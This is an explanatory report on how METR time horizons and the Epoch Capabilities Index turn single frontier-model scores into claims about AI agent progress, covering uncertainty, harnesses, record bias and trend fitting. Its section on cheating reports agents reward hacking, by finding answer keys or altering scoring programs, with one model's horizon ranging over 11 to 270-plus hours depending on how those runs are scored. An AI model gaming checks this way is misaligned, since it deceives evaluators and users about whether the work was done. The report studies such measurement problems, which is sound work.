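# Can one frontier model's results show how fast AI agents are improving?

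## What would it mean for one model to represent the field?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, without a person directing each step. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers keep releasing models that can do this, and outside groups test some of them. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks an agent can finish, based on how long they take a skilled human. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of capability.

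Public attention goes mostly to frontier models, which are at or near the highest measured capability when they are released. Record-setting models, which score higher than every earlier model on some measure, get the most attention. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the whole AI boom is speeding up or tapering off. But the field, meaning all developers' current models, includes many more models than the newest one at the top of that chart.

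A typical case is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated that it could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. That was twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the score did a lot to create the impression that AI progress was accelerating (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, she called her forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Both add that the estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours.

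Headlines often generalize from one model to "AI". On 20 November 2026, METR published a capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reported it under the headline *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, but the article attributes the week-long tasks to recent frontier models and names one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

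### What the twelve hours measure

The 12-hour figure is a time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people on a set of tasks, had agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the agents' success rate against the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%; a stricter version uses 80%.

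METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, says the horizon measures how hard a task is. It explicitly rejects many readers' interpretation of the number as run time, the length of time an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a 12-hour task in far less than 12 hours.

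Run time can also be much longer than the horizon. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recalls that by late 2025 Anthropic was saying Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole chat application. Yet the longest horizon METR had recorded for any model around then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both figures can be true, because an agent may keep going for 30 hours on one project and still fail most tasks that would take a person 30 hours.

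Running more agents at once adds run time without making any of them more capable. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that OpenAI's count of "agent workdays", each eight hours of continuous running, rose from 0.5 to 5.7 per researcher per day. The later figure is about 46 hours of agent work every 24 hours, more than one agent could do alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had an estimated success rate of 35% in October on tasks worth four to eight human hours.

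Every such score measures a model running inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop (some researchers call it a scaffold). The model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the loop repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. METR tries each model on a small practice set and then picks a harness for it, sometimes a general-purpose one and sometimes a developer's own product, such as Claude Code. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, argues that much of the recent advance probably comes from harnesses and other conventional software around the models. If he is right, other companies could match part of a record result by copying that software, without training a new model.

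### Four claims from one score

People use a score like that of Opus 4.6 to support four different claims. The first is that the best available agent can now do tasks of this kind. The second is that a typical leading developer can now build such an agent. The third is that anyone can have one, because open-weight models, whose trained parameters are free to download, can now do these tasks too. The fourth is that agents are improving at a particular rate, whether the claim is about the best agents, those of typical leading developers, or open-weight models.

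One sound score is strong evidence that a capable system exists, regardless of other developers' results, but the conditions behind the score still matter. Claude Opus 4.5 set its record for time horizon at 50% success, but its horizon at 80% success was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. A user who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time therefore gained very little from that record.

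Settings and budgets also affect how models compare. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that the two models ran at different reasoning settings, and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks against Fable's 113. On an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 led at its maximum setting and, one setting lower, the leading models tied at 62, according to the blogger Zvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

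In that tie, the record comes close to describing several leading developers at once, but it does not always do so. When GPT-5 took METR's record in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 for the previous record-holder, xAI's Grok 4, according to figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected on the forum LessWrong. Another post in *tdko's shortform* puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at about 80 minutes and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39. (Anthropic had a newer model out by then, so its figure may be a little low.) Taking GPT-5's score as typical of a leading developer would have overstated Google's by a factor of three and a half. The poster was surprised that Google's figure was so low, given how good the model was otherwise.

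A record set by a closed model gives no direct information about open-weight models. METR has tested a few open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and, in November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking. From then until May 2026, every model METR added to its chart was a closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Readers of the chart could see the best result improve during that time, but they couldn't tell whether open-weight models were improving too.

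A claim about speed needs at least two fairly exact scores. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon Cotra gives as about five hours. If Opus 4.6's horizon was twelve hours, the horizon doubled every two months. But if the true value was at the low end of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, the horizon hardly grew, and if it was at the high end, the horizon doubled every three weeks. Better data would still show only one company's pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's study of 5 November 2026 found that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. The study drew partly on unreleased models and covered no other developer.

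### Five developers, two years

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the claims can differ. Suppose that five developers each have one best model, and that all five models are scored on the same index. Only Developer E publishes its model's weights. The table gives the scores for the first year and for two alternative versions of the second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, leader pulls away | Year 2, others catch up |
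|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 150 | 162 | 151 |
| Developer B | 141 | 142 | 150 |
| Developer C | 138 | 139 | 149 |
| Developer D | 136 | 137 | 147 |
| Developer E (open-weight) | 130 | 131 | 140 |
| **Maximum** | 150 | 162 | 151 |
| **Median** | 138 | 139 | 149 |
| **Mean** | 139 | 142.2 | 147.4 |

When the leader pulls away, the record rises by 12 points and the median by one. A reporter who follows records would describe a huge leap, which would be accurate for developer A. The other four developers hardly improved, and people who depend on E's free model gained a single point. The mean rises by 3.2 points, but three quarters of that rise comes from A, so it would be misleading to read it as moderate progress by all five developers.

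When the other models catch up, the median rises by 11 points and the open-weight model by 10, so this is by far the better year for most developers and users. But the record rises only from 150 to 151, so someone looking at a chart of records could easily conclude that progress had slowed.

The maximum also tends to rise with the number of competitors. Suppose developers' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 points. The expected best of five is then about 8 points above the average, and the expected best of ten is nearly 11 above. Five new entrants of ordinary quality would raise the expected record by two or three points without any developer having improved. Measurement error raises the maximum too. When several models are close and their scores are noisy, the top score is more likely than the others to have been inflated by chance.

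### Where a single number comes from

The table depends on each model having one score on a common scale. In practice, results come from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Few models have been tested on all of them, and a benchmark stops being informative once the leading models get nearly everything right. A benchmark index combines these results into one number per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the index that comes up most often in arguments about the pace of progress.

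Its method resembles item response theory, which comes from the study of exams. Imagine students who have each answered a different selection of questions. Raw percentages would be unfair, since some students drew harder questions. Item response theory estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the record of who solved what: a question counts as hard if able students miss it, and a student counts as able for solving hard questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do much the same with models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Their basic equation is

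$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

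The equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero, and it has no natural unit either. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande, an old and now easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. (Epoch publishes the ECI itself on a rescaled version.) On their scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The equation then predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, which makes the two models look similar. On an invented harder benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 3, they would get 6% and 61%. The gap in capability is the same in both cases, but the scores would be close together on a benchmark that was far too easy or far too hard for both models.

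Ho and colleagues depart from the original theory in two ways. Item response theory uses the pass or fail on each question, but they use each benchmark's average score because question-level data often do not exist. As a result, arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its weight in the index. They also assume for simplicity that one number can describe a model, though they say this is false. That number predicts most benchmark scores reasonably well, but its errors follow a pattern by model family. Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while the reverse is true for Gemini models. METR's method also draws on item response theory, but Kwa and colleagues take a task's difficulty from the time people needed and estimate only the agent's ability.

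Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models on this index in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier was moving by 0.55 units a year, so the group spanned roughly four months of progress. It included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A record on this broad index was therefore decent evidence about several leading developers at that date, and much better evidence than METR's narrower measure had given a few months before. But the ten models may have come from fewer than ten developers, and the comparison doesn't cover companies further down.

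### When the maximum is the right number

Many questions about danger depend on the most capable model rather than the typical one, because one dangerous system would be enough to cause harm. Kwa and colleagues start from the possibility that a sufficiently capable AI could develop weapons of mass destruction, or copy itself and adapt outside human control. They note that many frontier developers have committed to setting their safeguards by measured capabilities. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of $T$, then at least one model is dangerous exactly when the maximum score reaches $T$. The median reaches $T$ only when at least half of the models have. With a threshold of 160 in the invented table, there is a dangerous model in the year the leader pulls away but not in the year of catching up, even though the average score is five points higher in the year of catching up.

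Which score is relevant depends on who could cause the harm. If the worry is what a company's own system might do, the highest score of any model is the relevant one. Published records give only a lower limit for it, since developers also have models they have not released. If the worry is that a stranger could download a model and strip out its safeguards, the highest score among open-weight models is the relevant one. In that case, with a threshold of 135, the catching-up year is the more dangerous of the two.

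Marcus's main complaint about METR's chart is that success half the time is a low bar and shows nothing about reliability. This is a serious objection for a business that sends an agent's work straight to customers, but it matters less for an attacker who can try again. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, however. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it had an even chance on the rest, it would succeed at least once in three tries on about 62% of the tasks, compared with 87.5% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance.

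The best model's result is a poor guide to how far AI agents have spread through the economy. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a later METR record, set by Claude Mythos Preview, will not by itself persuade companies to hand over the work. Adoption depends on how the systems people actually use perform on their own tasks, at the reliability they need. Even at OpenAI, which can use its own best models, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Using OpenAI's internal data, Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks the company's agents could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

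Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether models will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He has a good case on that question, since the tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, and none involves other agents. But the chart is still evidence that some system can do those tasks, which is already very informative for assessing some risks.

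The obvious way to measure the average pace is to compare the median result, or an average weighted by use, for the same set of developers at two dates. METR's chart was not built for this and cannot provide that comparison. METR warns against treating its reporting as a complete record even of the most capable models, and it tends to prioritise evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It left out some of the others because they were no longer available or needed too much rework, and some because they had been far from the frontier on release and were unlikely to change the trend.

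## How is one model's ability on long tasks measured, and how certain is the number?

METR tests each model on its chart with a set of tasks. The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They give "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions. A program marks each answer as a success or a failure.

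METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Around four people try each task. METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, successful times of one, two and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours. METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded, and uses a value from an expert instead.

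METR then chooses the agent's harness using practice tasks separate from the scored ones, because tuning it on the scored tasks would give the agent an unfair advantage. It runs the agent on every task six times, independently, and limits the time and tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for each run. Software and human reviewers look for cheating in the runs, and METR checks that the model had enough tokens to finish. The process takes at least one or two weeks.

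The last step turns more than a thousand successes and failures into one number. For each model METR fits a logistic curve:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\,\log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on tasks that take people $t$ minutes. The model's general ability sets $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so $\log_2 t = \alpha/\beta$ and the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

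Claude Opus 4.5 makes a convenient example because METR published two points on its curve in December 2025: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Two points are enough to recover the curve, which has $\alpha \approx 3.31$ and $\beta \approx 0.405$. The 50% horizon is then

$$2^{3.31/0.405} = 2^{8.17} \approx 288 \text{ minutes}$$

or 4 hours 48 minutes, a minute off because of rounding. For the 80% horizon, the left side of the equation is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, and $2^{(3.31-1.39)/0.405}$ comes to about 27 minutes.

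The same curve predicts 33% success on 16-hour tasks, so success falls slowly as tasks get longer. This makes it hard to pinpoint the task length at which the success rate is 50%. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 60% of the tasks around its horizon instead of 50%, and the whole curve had moved up accordingly, its horizon would have been about nine and a half hours, double the headline number.

### Too few long tasks

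A ten-point error is easy to make at the top of the range, where METR has few tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and only five take 16 or more. METR estimated the human time for 26 of those 31 tasks rather than measuring it.

Running each task six times adds little precision, because an agent that solves a task once will often solve it again. Suppose an agent always solves a third of the tasks and always fails another third, as GPT-5 did near its horizon, and has an even chance on the rest. Six runs on each of five such tasks give 30 results, but they estimate the success rate only about as precisely as single runs on seven different tasks would, with a standard error of 19 percentage points. The fitted curve also uses results from shorter tasks, which reduces the error in the horizon, but only if success keeps falling at the same rate on longer ones.

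A good measurement needs both tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. METR had few tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in METR's set that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Lee explains that with so few clear failures, METR could show that the model was better than its predecessors but had trouble putting an upper limit on its ability.

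To compute an interval, METR draws a new set of task families (groups of related tasks) at random from the existing ones, so some families appear more than once and others are left out. It does the same for the tasks and the runs, then fits the curve again. The spread of results over many repetitions gives the interval. When a draw leaves out most of the hard tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the estimated horizon rises sharply because few failures remain to lower it. The intervals therefore stretch much further upwards than downwards.

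| Model | 50% horizon | METR's interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

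The first four rows are METR's January 2026 values on the current tasks, so GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have higher values here than in the 2025 figures. Even for older models, the top of the interval is three or four times the bottom. David Rein of METR wrote about the recent results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The interval for Mythos Preview is proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't make it the better measurement. Redrawing the tasks shows how much the result depends on which of METR's existing tasks are in the set. It can't show how the model would do on tasks of 50 or 100 hours, because the set has almost none. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on the chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. It had known about the problem for some time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026)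 notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

In response to the claim that Mythos Preview "broke" the chart, Marcus fairly points out that the tasks are too easy only at a 50% success threshold and leave plenty of room at 80% or 95%. The model's 80% horizon is about four hours according to Naam, well within the range the tasks cover. For someone who only wants to know whether a new model beats an old one, the 80% horizon may soon be more informative than the 50% horizon. The threshold can't go much higher, though. METR says a 99% horizon would need many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken ones. If one short task in fifty has a faulty scoring program that rejects every answer, no model can score above 98% on the short tasks.

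### How long the tasks really take

METR's analysis treats the human times as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran it with the uncertainty in those times included. The intervals around the models' horizons became 14% wider, a small change compared with the effect of having so few long tasks.

Errors that run in one direction matter more. Suppose three people attempt a task, two finish in four hours, and the third gives up after ten. METR records four hours, although people like these would need longer on average to finish. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, even if the rest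 of the measurement were perfect.

METR itself thinks its times are probably too long for people who do equivalent work in their day-to-day jobs. Its contractors start with no knowledge of the project, while an employee may have worked on the same code for years. Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. The recorded times may therefore be much too long for someone who knows the project, even if they are too short for a newcomer. METR recommends reading its figures, including the twelve hours for Opus 4.6, as the time a newcomer would need.

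### When the agent cheats

An agent can pass a task without doing it, for example by finding the answer key or changing the program that scores it. METR calls this reward hacking. METR's reviewers decide which flagged runs to score again, and for some models that decision is a larger source of error than any other.

In June 2026, METR reported a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same tasks. METR did not consider the figures robust.

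An invented example shows how the spread arises. An agent does 60 runs on tasks that take people 12 hours. It succeeds honestly in 24, fails in 18 and cheats in 18. If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, the success rate is 40%. If it drops them, the rate is 24 out of 42, or 57%. If it counts them as successes, the rate is 70%. On a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5, these rates correspond to horizons of 6, 20 and 51 hours.

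None of the three options is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure is correct for a user who wanted the work done, but it may understate what the model can do, since some of those runs might have succeeded honestly. Dropping the runs assumes that the agent would have done as well in them as in the others, which is too generous if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck. Counting them as successes measures how well the agent gets past the scoring program. Another problem with the 270-hour reading is that it equals almost seven working weeks, and the tasks are far shorter than that.

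### What the harness adds

The harness can account for a large part of a score. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which it uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with a second harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory.

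OpenAI described the benchmark as saturated because of such results. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. The higher score shows that a system available in September 2026 could solve nearly all the puzzles. The lower score is better for deciding whether Astra was ahead of a rival, unless the rival also ran with software its developer had built for it.

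METR found much smaller effects in January 2026, when it compared Vivaria, the evaluation software it had built, with Inspect, the open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute that it was moving to. On the older tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Of five models, only o3 and GPT-4o had statistically significant differences in their task scores. On the newer tasks, three models' horizons were within a few minutes of their earlier values.

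This is reassuring about the move, but we can learn little from it about the harnesses that developers build around their own models, which METR also sometimes uses. Choosing a suitable harness for each model brings the result closer to the best the model can do, but two points on the chart may then differ partly because one company wrote better software.

### The shape of the curve

The estimate also depends on how the curve is fitted. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty used in curve fitting to keep the fitted values from becoming extreme. Penalising the slope makes the curve flatter. For a model that solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates the effect at up to 20% for recent models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*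 lists the first published value for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours and the corrected value as about 12. That difference is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian question something more basic. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. They tested this on the 228 tasks with results from 26 models. In their first alternative, a flexible curve $f$, known as a spline, replaces the straight line:

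$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Each model $j$ has its own ability $\alpha_j$, but all models share the slope $\beta$ and the curve $f$, which can only rise or stay level. METR researchers had already tried splines with little success. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because each model had its own spline. A shared curve is fitted to the results of all 26 models, so a few lucky or unlucky runs are less likely to change its shape.

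Their second alternative is a full item response model, which gives each task a hidden difficulty of its own,

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $T_i$ is the human time for task $i$. The term $\xi_{F(i)}$ makes all the tasks in a family harder or easier together, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers whatever is peculiar to the one task. Two tasks that both take people an hour can therefore differ a lot for an agent. The method also allows for repeated runs at the same task tending to end the same way, which METR's formula ignores.

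Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by cross-validation. They split the data into five parts and had each method predict each part after being fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions with rules that reward honest probabilities. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the agent succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. METR's formula with a single slope for all models beat the original version with separate slopes on all but one of twelve measures. Nguyen and Fithian report that their own estimates did better still.

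Their curve rises in a nearly straight line over most of its range, which supports METR's assumption there. But it is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are only a little harder for agents than two-minute ones. Under METR's formula, a hypothetical model with a horizon of two minutes and the same slope as before, 0.405, would solve about 17% of 30-minute tasks. If $f$ rises by only half a unit between 2 and 30 minutes, the model would solve 45% of them, and raising that success rate by five percentage points would move its horizon from 2 minutes to 30.

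A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both cover the same distance on METR's chart. GPT-4, at around four minutes, was in the flat stretch. The leading models of 2026 are far above it, so the finding changes comparisons with older models more than the newest scores. But it does affect horizons at 80% success. Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes, at the upper edge of the flat stretch, and on a curve of this shape a slightly worse performance would have reduced it to a few minutes.

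Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth on the chart, since a model's release date isn't used to estimate its horizon. Their method also can't make up for missing tasks. Cross-validation tests predictions only on tasks METR already has, so it can't show whether they are accurate for 50-hour tasks.

### Differences between models

When Opus 4.5 set its record, The Decoder objected that the test covered only 14 samples and pointed to a longer critique by Shashwat Goel. The full set had 170 tasks at the time, so the objection can only apply to the few that decide a leading model's score. Critics also say that a score based on so few tasks is easy to game. METR keeps tasks private and requires the companies that run open-weight models for it to retain no data. This makes it harder for developers to train on the tasks, but they can still train on similar ones. If a handful of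 long tasks decide the record, improving at two or three types of problem may be enough to set a new one.

METR replies that the differences between models are more certain than the absolute values. This is statistically sound because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the human times are too long by a factor of two, every horizon doubles and the ratios stay the same. When ErnestScribbler varied the analysis, the horizons moved a great deal, but the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every version. For the same reason, two overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good, since both models benefited if METR happened to pick unusually easy tasks.

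METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and compared the old and new horizons of seven models, which provides a rough check on the measurements. The models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance.

Comparisons between models are therefore reliable for rankings and fairly reliable for large differences, as long as the models' abilities are within the range the tasks can measure. They are much less reliable when an error affects only one of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating doesn't cancel out in a comparison with a model that rarely cheats, and neither does the effect of a harness that suits only one of them. Comparisons also fail at the top of the scale, because once two models solve nearly every task, the measured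 difference between them depends on a few runs.

ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could distort even the comparison between early and late models. The long tasks would then look shorter than they should relative to the short ones, and the results would understate the newest models' ability. Only METR has the data needed to test this.

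### Longer tasks and human judges

METR has responded to the ceiling by adding harder tasks. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026 ends "and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set. METR could hardly support the week-long horizons in Faisal's headline without such tasks, because a 40-hour working week is two and a half times the old 16-hour limit.

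However, human times are harder to establish for longer tasks. Paying four professionals to spend several weeks each on one task is expensive, and the times for the new tasks are estimates. METR has reduced one source of error but now relies more on the accuracy of these estimates. If people systematically misjudge how long a month of work takes, the new horizons will be off by the same factor.

The update includes an index called the MCI as well as time horizons, and its appendices describe the modelling behind the index separately from the checks on the horizons. Unlike a horizon, an index need not express ability in human time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this makes the ECI harder to interpret, because readers understand "twelve hours" without further explanation but not "150 points".

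METR also added tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports that coding-type skills continued to improve exponentially, so progress on automatically scored tasks would have been a poor predictor of these results.

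Tasks of this kind don't fit easily into the original method. If every model fails, no curve crosses 50%, and the result shows only that the models are not good enough yet. The scores also depend on who judges the work. METR's staff may have higher standards than other researchers, or different tastes, and six more runs by the same agent would not correct for that.

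## How do single results become a trend, and when does a new model depart from it?

A trend line is fitted to the scores of selected models, so a new model can look ordinary or astonishing depending on which earlier models someone chose. METR does not test every leading model. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. GPT-5.5 was among the leading models, since it scored about the same on the ECI as the best model released before it, according to Epoch AI.

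METR and Epoch normally fit their trends only to record-setting models, so the trends describe the best agents rather than typical ones. METR's selection of models also became narrower in January 2026, when it moved to its new tasks. Of the 14 models it re-estimated, 11 had set a record on release, compared with 17 of the original 33.

Including only record-setting models also means that tiny score differences can determine which models are part of the trend. GPT-5 Pro is part of Epoch's trend because it scored 150.29 when the record was 150.00, although its 90% confidence interval runs from 148.9 to 152.5. Claude Opus 4.6 doubled METR's record but is not part of Epoch's trend, because it scored 154.98, just below the 155.07 that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached two months earlier.

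### Why records come out too high

Suppose three models each have a true time horizon of four hours, and each model's measured horizon is equally likely to be two, four or eight hours. The record is the highest of the three measurements. The chance that all three are below eight hours is $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%. The other 70% of the time, the record is eight hours, although no model's true horizon is longer than four. The geometric mean of the record is 6.3 hours.

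METR's errors are smaller than this, counting only those that affect each model separately. When METR ran five models on the same tasks with its old and new evaluation software, each model's two horizons typically differed by about a quarter, which suggests an error of about 20% in each measurement. With errors of that size, the highest measurement among three equally good models would be about 15% too high on average, and the highest among ten would be about 30% too high. If the number of close competitors grew from three to ten, the record would rise by about 13% without any model having improved, which is equivalent to only three weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

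Earlier records are too high for the same reason, so most of the error cancels when we compare a new record with a line through the old ones. The error doesn't cancel if people single out a model because its score was surprising. Some of the surprise will then usually be luck, and a second measurement would on average be less impressive.

### Three doubling times from one chart

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line. The equation of the line is

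$$\log_2 H = a + b\,d$$

where $H$ is the time horizon and $d$ is the model's release date in days. The slope $b$ is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is $1/b$. The slope depends heavily on the first model in the fit, as METR's January 2026 figures show:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
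|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

The last two columns are calculated from the doubling times, with Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3-hour horizon as the starting point. A model with a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 would be far ahead of the 2019 trend, on the 2023 trend and far behind the 2024 trend.

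No single window is correct. A long window includes more models, so the trend is less sensitive to any one of them, but using it assumes that progress had the same causes in 2019 and 2025. It also includes only three models from before 2023, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and METR had to keep their old scores because it did not run them on the new tasks. A short window follows recent progress more closely but depends on fewer models. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024.

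The trend also depends on the tasks used to measure it. When METR changed its tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although METR had added no new models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A reader comparing the two doubling times could easily mistake the change in tasks for AI progress becoming a quarter faster.

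Later models hardly changed this estimate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will write their own software instead of buying it, repeated the fit with models released up to April 2026. It found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 102 to 154 days. The data included METR's correction of March 2026, which lowered recent horizons and so slowed the fitted trend. The study also followed METR's rule of leaving out any model with a horizon above 16 hours. That rule is sensible with these tasks, but leaving out results because they are high makes progress look slower than it was.

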